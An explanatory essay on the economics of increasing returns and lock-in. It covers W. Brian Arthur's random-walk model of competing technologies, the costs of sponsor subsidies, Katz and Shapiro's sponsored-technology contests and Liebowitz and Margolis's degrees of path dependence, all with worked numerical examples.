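# Whether a strategic agent can turn increasing returns into a predictable advantage

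## 1983: how chance picks a winner when nobody plans ahead

Some products, standards and technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. When several of these compete, small early accidents can decide which one takes the whole market. The economist W. Brian Arthur derived this result in 1983 for buyers who do not look ahead and technologies that nobody promotes. If an agent does look ahead and has money to spend, could it make its own victory likely enough for an outsider to predict the winner before the contest starts?

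### Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in

An option has increasing returns if the next adopter gains more by choosing it when more people have already adopted it. One cause is learning. As builders and users gain experience, later versions become cheaper or more reliable. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved fast once real designs had spent time in the air. Another cause is what economists call a network effect, where users gain from other people using the same product or standard. A telephone, for example, is worth more to its owner when more people have telephones.

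Many things have diminishing returns instead. *Increasing Returns*, a short summary on Arthur's website, gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway. The country has only so many good dam sites, and once builders have used them up, hydro power gets more expensive. Hydro power and petroleum end up sharing the energy market, and neither drives the other out.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how long an early choice can last under increasing returns. Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick writes in a survey for the economic history site EH.net that the British engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with a gauge of four feet eight and a half inches, which began with horse-drawn carts, and kept it for the first modern railways. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. But a new line saves money if its trains can run onto the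 lines it connects to, so builders nearly always copied the gauge of neighbouring lines, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's.

A process like this is path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the starting conditions and the merits of the options. It can end in lock-in, where one option is so far ahead that later adopters choose it regardless of their own tastes.

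Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that if several firms' costs all fall as they grow, one firm will end up with the industry. He could say only that it would be the one that first got a good start. Later theorists could list the possible end states of such a market but could not explain how it settled into one of them. Arthur (1994), in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls that by the early 1970s economists expected every properly specified problem to have exactly one solution, and that his teachers mentioned increasing returns mainly as a curiosity.

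### What "predictable" can mean

Three different claims go under the word "predictable" in this field, and much of the later argument comes from running them together.

- **Some option will win.** A forecaster can be sure that the market will end up with a single standard and have no idea which.
- **A named agent's option will win.** An agent has a *predictable advantage* if its probability of winning is well above chance and somebody could state that probability before the contest.
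- **A named agent's option will win at a cost worth paying.** An agent with deep enough pockets might secure the market and still end up poorer.

In a raffle with a thousand tickets, someone is certain to win, but a person holding one ticket has no reason to expect to. A person who buys all thousand knows in advance that she will win, though she will normally have paid more than the prize is worth.

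### A line of buyers with two tastes

Arthur opens his 1983 paper with an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the better it is to join them, so one side will win. Which side wins depends on chance events such as a dog running into the road. To go beyond this example, Arthur needed a model that represented such events.

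His model has two technologies, A and B, and an endless line of buyers whose old machines wear out one after another. A buyer whose machine has worn out has to choose at once and keeps the choice for good. Half of the buyers are of type R and prefer A. The other half, type S, prefer B. The types come up in random order, like heads and tails. Suppose that each type's preference is worth 10 points and that every earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 point to its payoff. Write nA and nB for the numbers of people who have already bought A and B:

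| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + nA | nB |
| Type S | nA | 10 + nB |

These buyers are short-sighted in that they consider only present payoffs. Each buys the version on sale that day, which stays fixed, so later adoptions don't change its value and no buyer has a reason to plan ahead. Arthur describes them as rational and perfectly informed when they choose.

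A's lead is d = nA − nB. An R buyer takes A as long as 10 + nA is more than nB, or d is above −10. An S buyer takes B as long as d is below 10. Between those two values, all buyers follow their own taste, so each R arrival raises the lead by one and each S arrival lowers it by one. The lead is therefore a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one coin at a time on fair tosses.

The walk stops at +10. Suppose 25 people have bought A and 15 have bought B. The next S buyer would get 25 points from A and 10 + 15 = 25 from B, and we assume that ties go to the leader. (If buyers followed their own taste in a tie, the barrier would be at 11 and nothing else would change.) Now A has 26 buyers, so the next S buyer gets 26 points from A and 25 from B. From here on both types buy A, and each sale widens A's lead. After another hundred sales, even the people who like B best would give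 up about 100 points by choosing it. The same happens in B's favour at −10. A lead of ten is the tipping point here, beyond which adoption continues towards lock-in without further help.

The walk is certain to reach one of the two barriers. A fair walk takes, on average, a number of steps equal to the product of its starting distances from the two barriers, so in this market the choices of about a hundred buyers determine what everyone after them buys.

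What is the chance that A wins? Let P(d) be that chance when A's lead is d. The next buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so

P(d) = ½ P(d + 1) + ½ P(d − 1).

A quantity that always equals the average of its two neighbours must lie on a straight line. At B's barrier P is 0 and at A's barrier it is 1, so the line climbs evenly from one to the other, and

P(A wins) = (distance to B's barrier) / (distance to B's barrier + distance to A's barrier).

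When neither side leads, the distances to the two barriers are 10 and 10, and A's chance of winning is one half. When A leads by 5, its chance is 15/20, or 75%. Each purchase between the barriers changes A's chance by five percentage points.

The distance to a barrier is a taste gap divided by the value of one earlier adoption to the buyers who have that taste. The payoff table that Puffert reproduces has a gap of 2 points and a gain of 1 point for every ten adoptions, which puts the barriers at 20. The two distances need not match, either. If R buyers preferred A by 30 points and everything else stayed as before, B would need a lead of 30 to convert them while A would still need only 10 to convert the S buyers, and A would win with probability 30/40. (Readers who check this against the 1983 paper will find a slip. The printed formula has the S buyers' gap where the R buyers' gap belongs,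 with the sign reversed, and in the symmetrical case it divides by zero.)

Every run of this model starts with no adopters of either technology and the same mix of tastes. Only the order in which adopters arrive differs. This is why Scott Page can distinguish path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to a reprint of Arthur's work.

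### How unpredictable is the winner?

Less than the fifty-fifty result suggests, once the balance between the two camps goes. Suppose that 55 buyers in every hundred are of type R. The lead now drifts upwards as it wanders, and the straight line no longer applies. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a web appendix that restates the model, gives the formula for this case, which is the old problem of the gambler's ruin. (Its formula for even odds has the barriers swapped, but the one for uneven odds is right.) With barriers at +10 and −10 it reduces to

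P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)¹⁰),

where p is the share of R buyers and q the share of S buyers. For p = 0.55 this comes to 88%. A share of 51% gives 60%, and if the barriers stood at 30 instead of 10, the same 51% would give A a chance of 77%, because a longer contest leaves more time for a small bias to tell. And if all buyers were of one type, there would be no gamble at all. The first would take the favourite, the second would have one more reason to do the same, and the other technology would never make a start.

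So the model rules out naming the winner under increasing returns only when the camps are evenly matched. Arthur's definition of "predictable" is much stricter than a predictable advantage requires, because he demands a forecast of A's market share whose error shrinks to zero as the market grows. With increasing returns, the share ends at zero or one, so an observer who gives A an 88% chance of winning has no forecast that meets this test, although most people would be happy to bet on those odds.

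The test is easy to meet under the other two regimes. With constant returns, earlier adoptions do not matter. R buyers always take A, S buyers always take B, and the lead follows a random walk without barriers. The lead can become large, but the market grows faster. After 10,000 buyers, a typical lead in either direction is about 100 (the square root of the number of buyers), which moves A's share from 50% to 50.5% or 49.5%. Diminishing returns keep the shares even closer to half. If every earlier adoption takes a point off a technology's payoff, R buyers switch to B as soon as A is about 10 ahead, and the lead shrinks again. After 10,000 buyers, A's share cannot be more than about a twentieth of a percentage point away from one half. In both regimes, any order of arrivals eventually leads to the same shares, except for sequences with probability zero. Arthur calls such processes ergodic,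 a term from physics. Under increasing returns, by contrast, small early events can have a lasting effect on the shares.

Lock-in is fairly robust, but it has limits. Arthur notes that it survives if there are more than two technologies, and if the payoffs follow curves, provided that the lead at which buyers switch stays the same. If every buyer has a slightly different taste, buyers shift gradually toward the leader instead of switching at a sharp barrier, and one technology can still push out the other under suitable conditions. If learning is exhausted after a while and payoffs level off, the market comes to resemble the one with constant returns, and both technologies can survive. The barriers may also recede as the market grows, and if they recede fast enough, the random walk may never reach them.

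Arthur says plainly that how much of the real economy works like this remained to be proven. His evidence is a handful of cases, including the QWERTY typewriter keyboard and the petrol car. Petrol gained its edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were for a time better than the steam cars of the day, and large producers such as Ransom Olds switched to it. To support the idea that steam might have done as well, Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam system could match the weight of a conventional car engine at no greater fuel cost. That is an engineer's estimate for a car that nobody had developed, and Arthur himself warns against trusting such claims too far. A clearer example is the clock in Florence cathedral, built in 1433, whose hand runs anticlockwise. Neither direction is better, but clockwise had no rival after about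 1550.

### No manipulation, and an observer with limited sight

Two passages of the 1983 paper matter more for the later debate than the theorem does.

Arthur uses the word "competition" in an "unconscious, passive sense". Anybody may adopt A or B, and the technologies are "not subject to strategic influence or manipulation". In a footnote, he excludes patented techniques, proprietary methods and trade secrets, since their owners can set a price for them. Economists later used the term "sponsor" for an agent that owns or controls an option and can spend money to promote it. Arthur's market has no sponsors. He knew that this was a large omission, and in his list of open questions at the end he asks what happens when strategic manipulation is possible, "as would be likely with competing products". In his website summary, he includes strategy without comment, writing that a firm may get ahead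 "by chance or clever strategy" and that either can start the process.

The fifty-fifty result has no bearing on whether a sponsor can steer such a market, because Arthur assumed there were no sponsors. A sponsor of A would probably want extra adoptions before the walk reaches a barrier, since each one adds five percentage points to A's chance of winning until then and nothing afterwards. Governments are the one kind of agent Arthur allows to interfere. He advises a government with a clear favourite to "tilt" the process towards it at the outset, because only events at certain times have any influence, whereas under diminishing returns the timing matters little. He does not estimate what the tilt would cost, and he warns that it may be hard to tell which technology deserves it.

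The other passage defines the accidents. The model's observer knows the payoffs, the two tastes, their proportions and everything else except when the buyers' old machines will wear out. To that observer, the order of R and S buyers looks like a series of coin tosses. Arthur then defines "historical small events" as events or conditions outside the observer's knowledge, beyond the "resolving power" of the observer's model. The definition does not depend on size, so a war would count as a small event if the model left wars out. It does not require real randomness either. Arthur takes what he calls the Laplacian position, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that with complete knowledge even dice become determinate.

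The probability of one half therefore reflects what a particular observer does not know. An observer who had the full list of wear-out dates would know the winner before the first sale. Even partial knowledge of the list helps. Someone who knows that 13 of the first 20 buyers will be of type R, and that the lead will stay inside the barriers until then, knows that A will be 6 ahead and have an 80% chance of winning, while everybody else still puts its chance at 50%.

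One of Arthur's own examples shows that it becomes harder to say what counts as chance once people have plans. He supposes that road and rail compete for freight, that both get cheaper with volume, and that a small event tips the balance. The event might be the opening of a new industrial region or "a timely lobbying effort". An economist with a model of freight costs would treat the lobbying as an accident, even though the lobbyist planned it.

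Better knowledge alone would still not give anybody a predictable advantage, because Arthur's observer can only watch. If B had an owner who saw the list of dates and learned that A was going to win, the owner could sell out early or place a bet, but could not save B without some means of changing what buyers do. An agent that wants to win needs both foresight and influence over buyers, and the 1983 model gives its observer only limited foresight and gives nobody that influence. Arthur also doubts that foresight can ever be complete, since any model of finite size misses some events and increasing returns may magnify exactly those. He does not try to say how much a better model would help in practice.

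### What the published version added

The paper took six years to get published. Arthur writes in his 1994 book that he sent it to the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review* again under a new editor, and finally the *Economic Journal*, which printed it in March 1989 after a second appeal. He had kept the mathematics simple so that undergraduates could follow it. He came to think this was a crucial mistake, because referees could not admire the paper for its technique and it did not solve any problem the profession recognised. Page counts more than 13,000 citations of the paper since then.

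The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), covers a case that Arthur had only guessed about in the working paper. In this case, buyers care about future adoptions as well as past ones, as they would with a telephone standard, and form rational expectations about what later buyers will choose. Arthur finds that this foresight can make lock-in worse. This may be because, in the random walk, an S buyer who expects A to prevail has a reason to adopt it before A's lead reaches 10. That brings the barrier closer, so fewer accidents are enough to settle the outcome.

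In the passages that Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009) reproduces, Arthur adds unexpected successes of prototypes, political circumstances and the whims of early developers to the list of accidents. Two of these three involve people who may have acted knowingly.

The 1989 paper also puts numbers on a point that the working paper had made with a sketch of two curves, and this example later drew most of the criticism. All buyers now have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and gains 1 point with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 points with every ten. B would be worth more than A once each had more than 30 adopters, and after 90 adoptions it would be worth 31 points against A's 19. But the first buyer chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and each adoption makes A more attractive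 to the next buyer while B stays at 4. Chance plays no part, and A is certain to win from the start even though it is worse in the long run. Twenty early adopters would have brought B level with an untried A, but each of them would have had to accept less than A offered, and nobody owns B in Arthur's market, so nobody would profit from compensating them.

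## 1983 to 1986: what a subsidy to early adopters can buy

Suppose that technology A in Arthur's random walk belongs to someone who wants it to win and has money to spend. The rest of the model stays the same. R buyers prefer A by 10 points, S buyers prefer B by 10, and a lead of 10 locks the market in. B still has no owner, so nobody responds to A's owner. Payments are measured in the same points as payoffs, so a payment of 3 points makes up for a product that is worse by 3.

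### What it costs to make a win certain

The simplest scheme is a flat subsidy of 2 points for everyone who adopts A. R buyers now stay with A until it is 12 behind instead of 10, and S buyers switch to A when it leads by 8. A's chance of winning rises from 50% (10/20) to 60% (12/20).

The subsidy is poor value. A random walk that starts 12 steps from one barrier and 8 from the other lasts 96 steps on average. Half of those steps are sales of A, so the owner pays about 48 subsidies before the market tips. If A reaches a lead of 8, the owner pays two more buyers to extend the lead to 10 and can then stop. In total, the owner spends about 98 points on average to raise A's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Nearly all the money goes to R buyers who would have bought A anyway.

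A better scheme pays only the buyers who would otherwise choose B, and pays them just enough to switch. At the start, an S buyer gets 10 points from B and nothing from A, so the owner must pay 10, plus a little to break the tie. A then leads by 1, and the next S buyer needs only 9. R buyers take A without payment. Since every buyer now takes A, the lead grows by one with each sale and reaches 10 after ten sales. If all ten buyers are of type S, the owner pays 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 points. On average half are, so the expected total is 27.5.

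A is now certain to win, and the owner did not need to forecast the order in which buyers would arrive, because the rule depends only on A's current lead and the taste of the buyer who is choosing. Knowing in advance when each old machine will wear out would let the owner work out the cost of the subsidy, but it would not make A's win any more certain.

The owner needs to recognise S buyers, because R buyers have a reason to pose as S buyers to get the payment. If the owner cannot tell them apart, it has to make everyone the same offer, which costs it 55 every time.

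Could the owner save money by letting an S buyer go and hoping for a run of R buyers? From a lead of d, the average cost of a certain win is

(10 − d)(11 − d) / 4.

If the owner doesn't pay the first S buyer, A falls 1 behind, and making A certain to win from there costs 33 points. If the owner pays this buyer 10 points, A moves 1 ahead, and making it certain to win costs another 22.5, for a total of 32.5. Waiting therefore costs half a point more, and the difference is the same at all other leads between the barriers.

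An owner who will accept some risk gets more from each point spent by waiting. Suppose the owner spends nothing until A leads by 5 and then starts to pay S buyers. In two cases out of three, A reaches that lead before it falls 10 behind, and the remaining payments then average 7.5 points.

| Plan for A's owner | A's chance of winning | Average cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 50% | 0 |
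| Pay 2 to every adopter of A until A leads by 10 | 60% | about 98 |
| Wait for a lead of 5, then pay each S buyer the gap | 67% | 5 |
| Pay each S buyer the gap from the start | 100% | 27.5 |

The best plan depends on how much winning the market is worth, so an owner who can guarantee victory may be right not to. If winning is worth 50 points, the owner gets 28 on average by waiting for a lead of 5, compared with 25 by doing nothing and 22.5 by buying certainty. If it is worth 100 points, buying certainty is best, with 72.5 against 62 for waiting and 50 for doing nothing.

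### Why the date of the subsidy matters so much

The cost of guaranteeing a win for A grows roughly with the square of the distance A still has to cover. If A's owner starts subsidizing buyers when A is 9 sales behind, one step before B locks in, a certain win costs 95 points on average and up to 190. Once B has locked in, even R buyers want payment to choose A. If B then makes another hundred sales, leaving A 110 behind, the next R buyer asks for 100 points and the next S buyer for 120, so a flat subsidy of 2 points attracts nobody. Guaranteeing A's win from there costs more than 6,000 points.

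Arthur gives no such figures, but they fit his advice that governments tilt the process at the outset. He adds that this works especially well when the preferred technology is already close to lock-in. In the example, an owner whose technology leads by 9 can lock it in by spending half a point on average.

He also warns against subsidies that try to keep two rivals in balance, such as road and rail. A small subsidy to the one that is behind does not bring it back, while a large one swings the whole market and drives out the other. He calls this a razor-edge. Arthur writes in the abstract of the 1989 version that standard tax or subsidy policies cannot easily change a locked-in path. This applies to markets that have already tipped, so it is compatible with the finding that a modest sum, spent early on the right buyers, decides the outcome.

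### Letting later buyers pay

Arthur considered two ways to fund the exploration of promising but undeveloped technologies. A government could subsidize early adoption, but it may be hard to know what a technology will eventually return, and he cites the controversy over solar energy subsidies. Alternatively, early adopters could get a limited right to compensation from later users, much like a patent. Arthur thought this would be only partly effective, because latecomers can easily get around a right that covers one narrow design, while a broad one, such as a right covering all steam propulsion, keeps others from exploring the technology.

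A private owner can recover a subsidy to early users through the price it charges later ones. In Arthur's example of the slow starter, all buyers have the same tastes, and B begins 6 points behind A but gains 3 with every ten adoptions. Suppose B's owner pays each early buyer the difference between B and an A that no one has adopted. The first buyer gets 6 points, the next 5.7, and so on down to nothing after twenty buyers, for a total of 63 points. B then becomes the better product, and the owner can charge each buyer the growing difference. The owner has earned back the 63 points by the forty-first buyer and gains from every later sale.

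Economists call this penetration pricing, which means selling cheaply or below cost at first to earn more once adoption has spread. *Coordination and Lock-In*, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's 2006 survey of markets with network effects, treats it at length and compares it to Gillette's old practice of giving away razors and making money on the blades. Gillette made its money from the same customer who got the razor, whereas with network effects one customer's adoption raises what other customers will pay.

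A seller cannot profitably subsidize early adopters of a technology that anyone may sell, because competitors will undercut that seller as soon as the product catches on. But an owner who is free to raise the price later will do so, and buyers who expect this are less keen to adopt. Farrell and Klemperer think the owner usually still has the advantage, because early adopters probably respond more to the current price than to subtle predictions about later prices. An owner who needs to reassure buyers can give up some control, for instance by promising to license the technology freely after a delay.

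### Markets with no sponsor, one or two

Once two owners can both spend, each has to reckon with the other's money. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, analysed this contest. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro use a model with two periods and two incompatible technologies. One group of buyers arrives in each period, and buyers gain when others choose the same technology. One technology can be better or cheaper today and the other tomorrow. Katz and Shapiro report a different result for each pattern of ownership:

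- With no sponsors, the technology that is superior today has the advantage and is likely to dominate the market.
- With one sponsor, the sponsored technology has the advantage, and buyers may adopt it even if it is inferior.
- With two sponsors, the technology that will be superior tomorrow has the advantage.

A small example shows why. Each group has a single buyer, production costs nothing, and each buyer gains 6 points if both choose the same technology. A is worth 10 points in both periods. B is worth 8 in the first period and 13 in the second, perhaps because its makers will have a better version by then. Everyone knows these numbers.

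When both products sell at cost, the second buyer chooses the same product as the first. If the first buyer took A, the second gets 10 + 6 = 16 points from A and 13 from B. If the first took B, the second gets 13 + 6 = 19 points from B and 10 from A.

Without sponsors, both products sell at cost, which here is zero. The first buyer expects the second to make the same choice and therefore compares 10 + 6 = 16 points from A with 8 + 6 = 14 from B. Both buyers choose A. Only the first buyer's preference counts, although the second would have gained more if both had chosen B. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern the New Hampshire Theorem, after the American state whose early primary gives it extra influence over the choice of a presidential candidate.

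Now suppose each technology has an owner who looks ahead. If A wins the first buyer, its owner can charge the second up to 3 points (16 − 13) before B becomes the better deal. If B wins the first buyer, its owner can charge the second up to 9 (19 − 10). These later earnings limit what each owner will lose on the first sale. A's owner will pay the first buyer up to 3, which makes A worth at most 19 to that buyer. B's owner can match this by paying 5, since 14 + 5 = 19, and could have paid up to 9. B wins both buyers, and its owner pays 5 to the first, earns 9 from the second and keeps 4.

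The table shows the four combinations of short-sighted and forward-looking owners, including the two in which only one owner looks ahead. A short-sighted owner in this example never sells below cost, because that owner sees no future gain from a loss today. Ties go to the owner who could afford a better offer.

| Who looks ahead | First buyer | Second buyer | Winner | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
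| Neither owner | pays 2 for A | pays 3 for A | A | 5 |
| Only A's owner | pays 2 for A | pays 3 for A | A | 5 |
| Only B's owner | receives 2 for taking B | pays 9 for B | B | 7 |
| Both owners | receives 5 for taking B | pays 9 for B | B | 4 |

Foresight changes the winner only when B's owner has it, because only B's later advantage can pay for a large enough subsidy. If only A's owner looks ahead, A wins, as it would have anyway. If both look ahead, B still wins, but A's owner forces B's owner to pay 5 points instead of 2, and the extra 3 go to the first buyer. The second buyer can no longer hold out for a better deal and gets 10 points in both cases where B wins, compared with 16 in the market without sponsors.

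This example involves no chance, so anyone who knows the numbers can name the winner beforehand. B's owner therefore has a fully predictable advantage. But an outsider who knew only which owner was cleverer could not name the winner, because the outcome also depends on who has the better product coming.

### When the worse technology wins

B's victory in this example is good for the market as a whole. Before any payments, the two buyers get a total of 14 + 19 = 33 points of value if both take B, and 32 if both take A. Subsidies have corrected the first buyer's excessive influence.

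They can also make the inferior technology win. Suppose B's value is only 7 for the first buyer and 12 for the second, so that two buyers of B get 31 points between them and A is the better choice overall. B has a far-sighted sponsor and A has none. The first buyer would get 16 from A and 13 from B, so B's sponsor pays that buyer 3 to choose B. The second buyer would then get 18 from B and 10 from A, so the sponsor can charge 8 and make a profit of 5 across the two sales.

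B can win even if it is inferior in both periods. If B were worth 8 in each period and A were worth 10, B's sole sponsor could still pay the first buyer 2 points and charge the second 4. The first buyer would end up with 16 points, the same as if both had taken A, but the second would end up with 10 instead of 16. A loses only because nobody stands to profit from its later sales, so nobody subsidizes its early adoption.

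If A also has a far-sighted owner, A wins in this last case, because that owner could pay the first buyer up to 8 points. But B still wins when it is worth 7 and then 12. A's owner is then willing to pay up to 4 points and B's owner up to 8, so the first buyer can get 20 points from A and 21 from B.

The reason is that a later advantage counts twice. Write E for A's advantage with the first buyer, L for B's advantage with the second, and M for the gain from matching, which has to be larger than L for the second buyer to follow the first. A's owner can earn M − L from the second buyer, and B's owner can earn M + L. B's owner can therefore outbid A's when

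(M + L) − (M − L) > E, or 2L > E.

The gain from matching cancels out because it raises both owners' prizes by the same amount. A better second version raises what B's owner would earn after winning and lowers what A's owner would, so L counts twice in the owners' condition. Buyers as a group are better off with B only when L is greater than E. With values of 7 and 12, E is 3 and L is 2, so the owners' condition is met but the buyers' is not.

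Farrell and Klemperer derive the same double counting from differences in production cost, and show that it depends on whether the loser of the first round stays in the market. In the example so far, the loser stays and limits what the winner can charge. If the loser always leaves, the winner can charge the second buyer the full value of the product. Each owner's best offer to the first buyer then equals the total value of that technology to both buyers, so the better technology wins. In the original example, B would win by 33 to 32, and with B at 7 and 12, A would win by 32 to 31.

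### Staying power, borrowing and compatibility

The outcome can also depend on the owners' reputations, apart from the products themselves. Suppose the original values hold, with B at 8 and then 13, and everyone knows that B's owner would give up after losing the first buyer while A's owner would keep competing. If A wins the first buyer, its owner will face no competition for the second and can charge the full 16 points. If B wins, its owner can still charge only 9, because A remains on sale. A's owner can now make the first buyer an offer worth 16 + 16 = 32 points, against 14 + 9 = 23 from B. A wins by paying 7 and later earning 16, which reverses the earlier result even though its owner never has to compete for the second buyer. Farrell and Klemperer describe this as a bias towards the firm with a reputation for persistence.

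A limit on borrowing can also reverse the result. B's owner must pay 5 points before earning 9. If lenders will advance only 4, B's best offer is worth 18 to the first buyer, and A's owner can match it by paying 2 and still make a profit of 1. Farrell and Klemperer list borrowing constraints among the reasons why early prices may not reflect later profits.

Another obstacle arises when the price has to fall below zero, as it does for B here. Network effects normally come from use, and someone who is paid to take a product may never use it, so a sponsor who gives away thousands of copies may gain adopters who add no value for anyone else. Farrell and Klemperer also note that owners can spend the money on unproductive marketing instead of better offers. Such spending may still win the market, but it doesn't benefit the early buyers.

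An owner can sometimes decide whether any technology wins the whole market. If A and B were compatible, each buyer would get the 6 points for matching whichever technology the other chose. The first would take A and the second B, for a total of 16 + 19 = 35 points, more than either technology can deliver alone. A's owner would earn 2 and B's owner 3. But B's owner earns 4 when the technologies are incompatible, so it has a reason to block compatibility unless A's owner shares some of the gain. This agrees with another of Katz and Shapiro's findings, that markets tend to supply too little compatibility, although too much standardisation can happen too.

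### How well the owners have to see

At least one later model favours the early advantage over an equal later one. *New Network Goods* considers an advantage that lies outside the product, such as a more successful introductory campaign. If most consumers prefer one firm in the first period and the other firm has an equal advantage in the second, the firm with the early advantage wins. Under the rule above, the other firm would win because its later advantage counts twice. The two-sponsor result of Katz and Shapiro therefore depends on where the advantage comes from, and it does not show that a future advantage generally beats a present one.

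The result also depends on how strong the network effect is. If the gain from matching in the original example is 2 points instead of 6, a second buyer who finds A in place gets 12 from A and 13 from B, and so chooses B. A's owner would like to promise the first buyer that the second will also choose A, but keeping that promise would mean selling to the second buyer at a loss after the first had paid. B's owner can make the same promise and profit from keeping it. Farrell and Klemperer report that Katz and Shapiro also found an advantage for the later technology here, because of this difference and not because of double counting.

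Farrell and Klemperer expect that later profits usually have too little influence on early prices, though this is their judgement rather than a measurement. They write that the arguments for a strong influence rely heavily on firms' ability to predict those profits and build them into today's prices. They add that the problem is probably smaller for established or sponsored products than for new or unsponsored ones.

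The example shows how predictable B's improvement must be for B to win. The matching gain is again 6 and both owners look ahead, but B's improvement may now fail. B will be worth 13 points with probability q and otherwise stay at 8. After winning the first buyer, B's owner can expect to earn 9q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 5q. A's owner, after winning that buyer instead, can expect 3q + 8(1 − q), or 8 − 5q. Adding each product's own value to the first buyer, B's owner can offer up to 18 + 5q and A's owner up to 24 − 5q, so B wins only if q is above 60%.

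So A wins at even odds. But suppose the improvement will succeed and only B's owner knows it. A's owner, who still thinks the odds are even, will pay the first buyer up to 5.5. B's owner can match that offer by paying 7.5, earn 9 from the second buyer, and come out 1.5 ahead. B's owner can therefore use better knowledge to change the winner, which the observer in Arthur's model could not do because they had nothing to spend.

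An owner who is confident but wrong can also win the market. If both owners are sure that the new version will be worth 13, B's owner pays 5 to get the first buyer. If the version then fails and B stays at 8, the second buyer still follows the first, but will pay only 4. B's owner then has the whole market but is one point worse off than if A had won it.

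## The 1990s: the claim that foresight and ownership remove accidents

A worse technology should rarely win by accident if a sponsor can profit by supporting a better one through its weak early stage. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis generalized this argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They wrote that a market gets stuck with a worse option it could have avoided only if someone knows which option is better but fails to profit from that knowledge, and buyers know little more than what the next adopter stands to gain. They thought real markets would rarely meet both conditions.

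### Harmless, regrettable and avoidable lock-in

They complained that other writers used "path dependence" for three different claims, and they separated these using the contest between the VHS and Betamax video-recorder formats. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary and lasting but harmless, which they called first-degree path dependence. The path dependence was second-degree if Betamax later proved better but nobody could have known this when buyers chose, so that the outcome was regrettable but nobody's mistake. Third-degree path dependence requires that someone knew, or could have found out, that Betamax was better, and that there was a workable way of getting it. Only the third claim conflicts with the standard economic view that people pursuing their own gain will reach an efficient outcome.

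The argument depends heavily on what "workable" means. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a switch like any other cost, so if bringing millions of users together would cost more than they would gain, the market has not failed. This makes avoidable lock-in rare partly by definition. But they also make the empirical claim that when an improvement is known and worth more than it costs, somebody will find a way to get paid for bringing it about.

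### Two landowners and a hundred firms

To show how, they adapted Arthur's slow-starter example, in which technology B begins well behind A but improves faster. In their version, the technologies are two building sites, and the adopters are firms that gain from being near other firms. Each firm's payoff depends only on how many firms came to the site before it.

A firm that knew these payoffs would not want to go first at either site, because it would always do better by waiting. A landowner can solve this problem by offering the early firms cheap leases or cash, then recovering the money by charging later firms higher rents.

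The table gives Arthur's payoffs in steps of ten firms, with running totals for each site.

| Firms | Payoff per firm at A | Payoff per firm at B | Total at A so far | Total at B so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 40 |
| 11–20 | 11 | 7 | 210 | 110 |
| 21–30 | 12 | 10 | 330 | 210 |
| 31–40 | 13 | 13 | 460 | 340 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 16 | 600 | 500 |
| 51–60 | 15 | 19 | 750 | 690 |
| 61–70 | 16 | 22 | 910 | 910 |
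| 71–80 | 17 | 25 | 1,080 | 1,160 |
| 81–90 | 18 | 28 | 1,260 | 1,440 |
| 91–100 | 19 | 31 | 1,450 | 1,750 |
| 101–110 | 20 | 34 | 1,650 | 2,090 |

Suppose both owners expect 100 firms. Liebowitz and Margolis say that A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 points on inducements and B's owner up to 2,090. Each figure is meant to be the sum of all the firms' payoffs at that site, which is the most its owner could collect in rent. The figure for A is right, but the figure for B mistakenly includes an eleventh step of ten firms. That makes it the total for 110 firms, and A's total for 110 firms would be 1,650. With 100 firms, B's owner could spend up to 1,750.

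The slip does not change the winner. B's owner can offer the firms slightly more than 1,450, which A's owner cannot match, and still keep almost 300. With fewer firms the result changes. The two totals are equal at 70 firms, and below that A's owner can afford the higher bid. (Liebowitz and Margolis put the turning point at fifty adoptions, but by their own method A is still ahead there, by 600 to 500.)

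These totals assume that the winning owner can charge each firm everything the site is worth to it. As in the contest between two sponsors, that holds only if the loser leaves the market, and Liebowitz and Margolis themselves note that the benefits available in one city limit the rents in the other. Suppose the owners compete for the first ten firms and the loser then offers its empty land free. If B has won, any later firm can still get 10 points by going to A, so B's owner can charge only the excess over 10. If A has won, a firm that leaves gets only 4 points from B, so A's owner can charge everything above 4. The most each owner can offer the first ten firms is the sum of their own payoffs and these later rents, which is 1,090 points for A and 850 for B. A now wins with 100 firms, although B would create more wealth, and B needs about 130 firms to win.

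### Who wins if the argument is right

In the landowners' contest, B wins because it is worth more to its owner, even if A's owner is more far-sighted. As in the contest between two sponsors, anyone who knows the numbers can name the winner. Liebowitz and Margolis mean this kind of prediction when they describe the standard theory as one of "relentlessly rational behavior leading to efficient, and therefore predictable, outcomes".

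Cleverness matters again if knowledge is unequal and an agent can choose which option to own. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that someone who knows a technology is undervalued could buy it at a price that reflects what everyone else expects. Suppose everyone else expects 60 firms, so that A should win by 750 to 690 and land at B is cheap. A speculator who knows that 100 firms are coming buys site B. A's owner stops bidding at 750, so the speculator wins the firms for slightly more than that and later collects up to 1,750 in rent. The profit is nearly 1,000 before subtracting the price of the land, compared with 300 if both owners had known the true number. Foresight changes the winner here. The strategy works only if A's owner doesn't take the speculator's high bids as a sign that more firms are coming.

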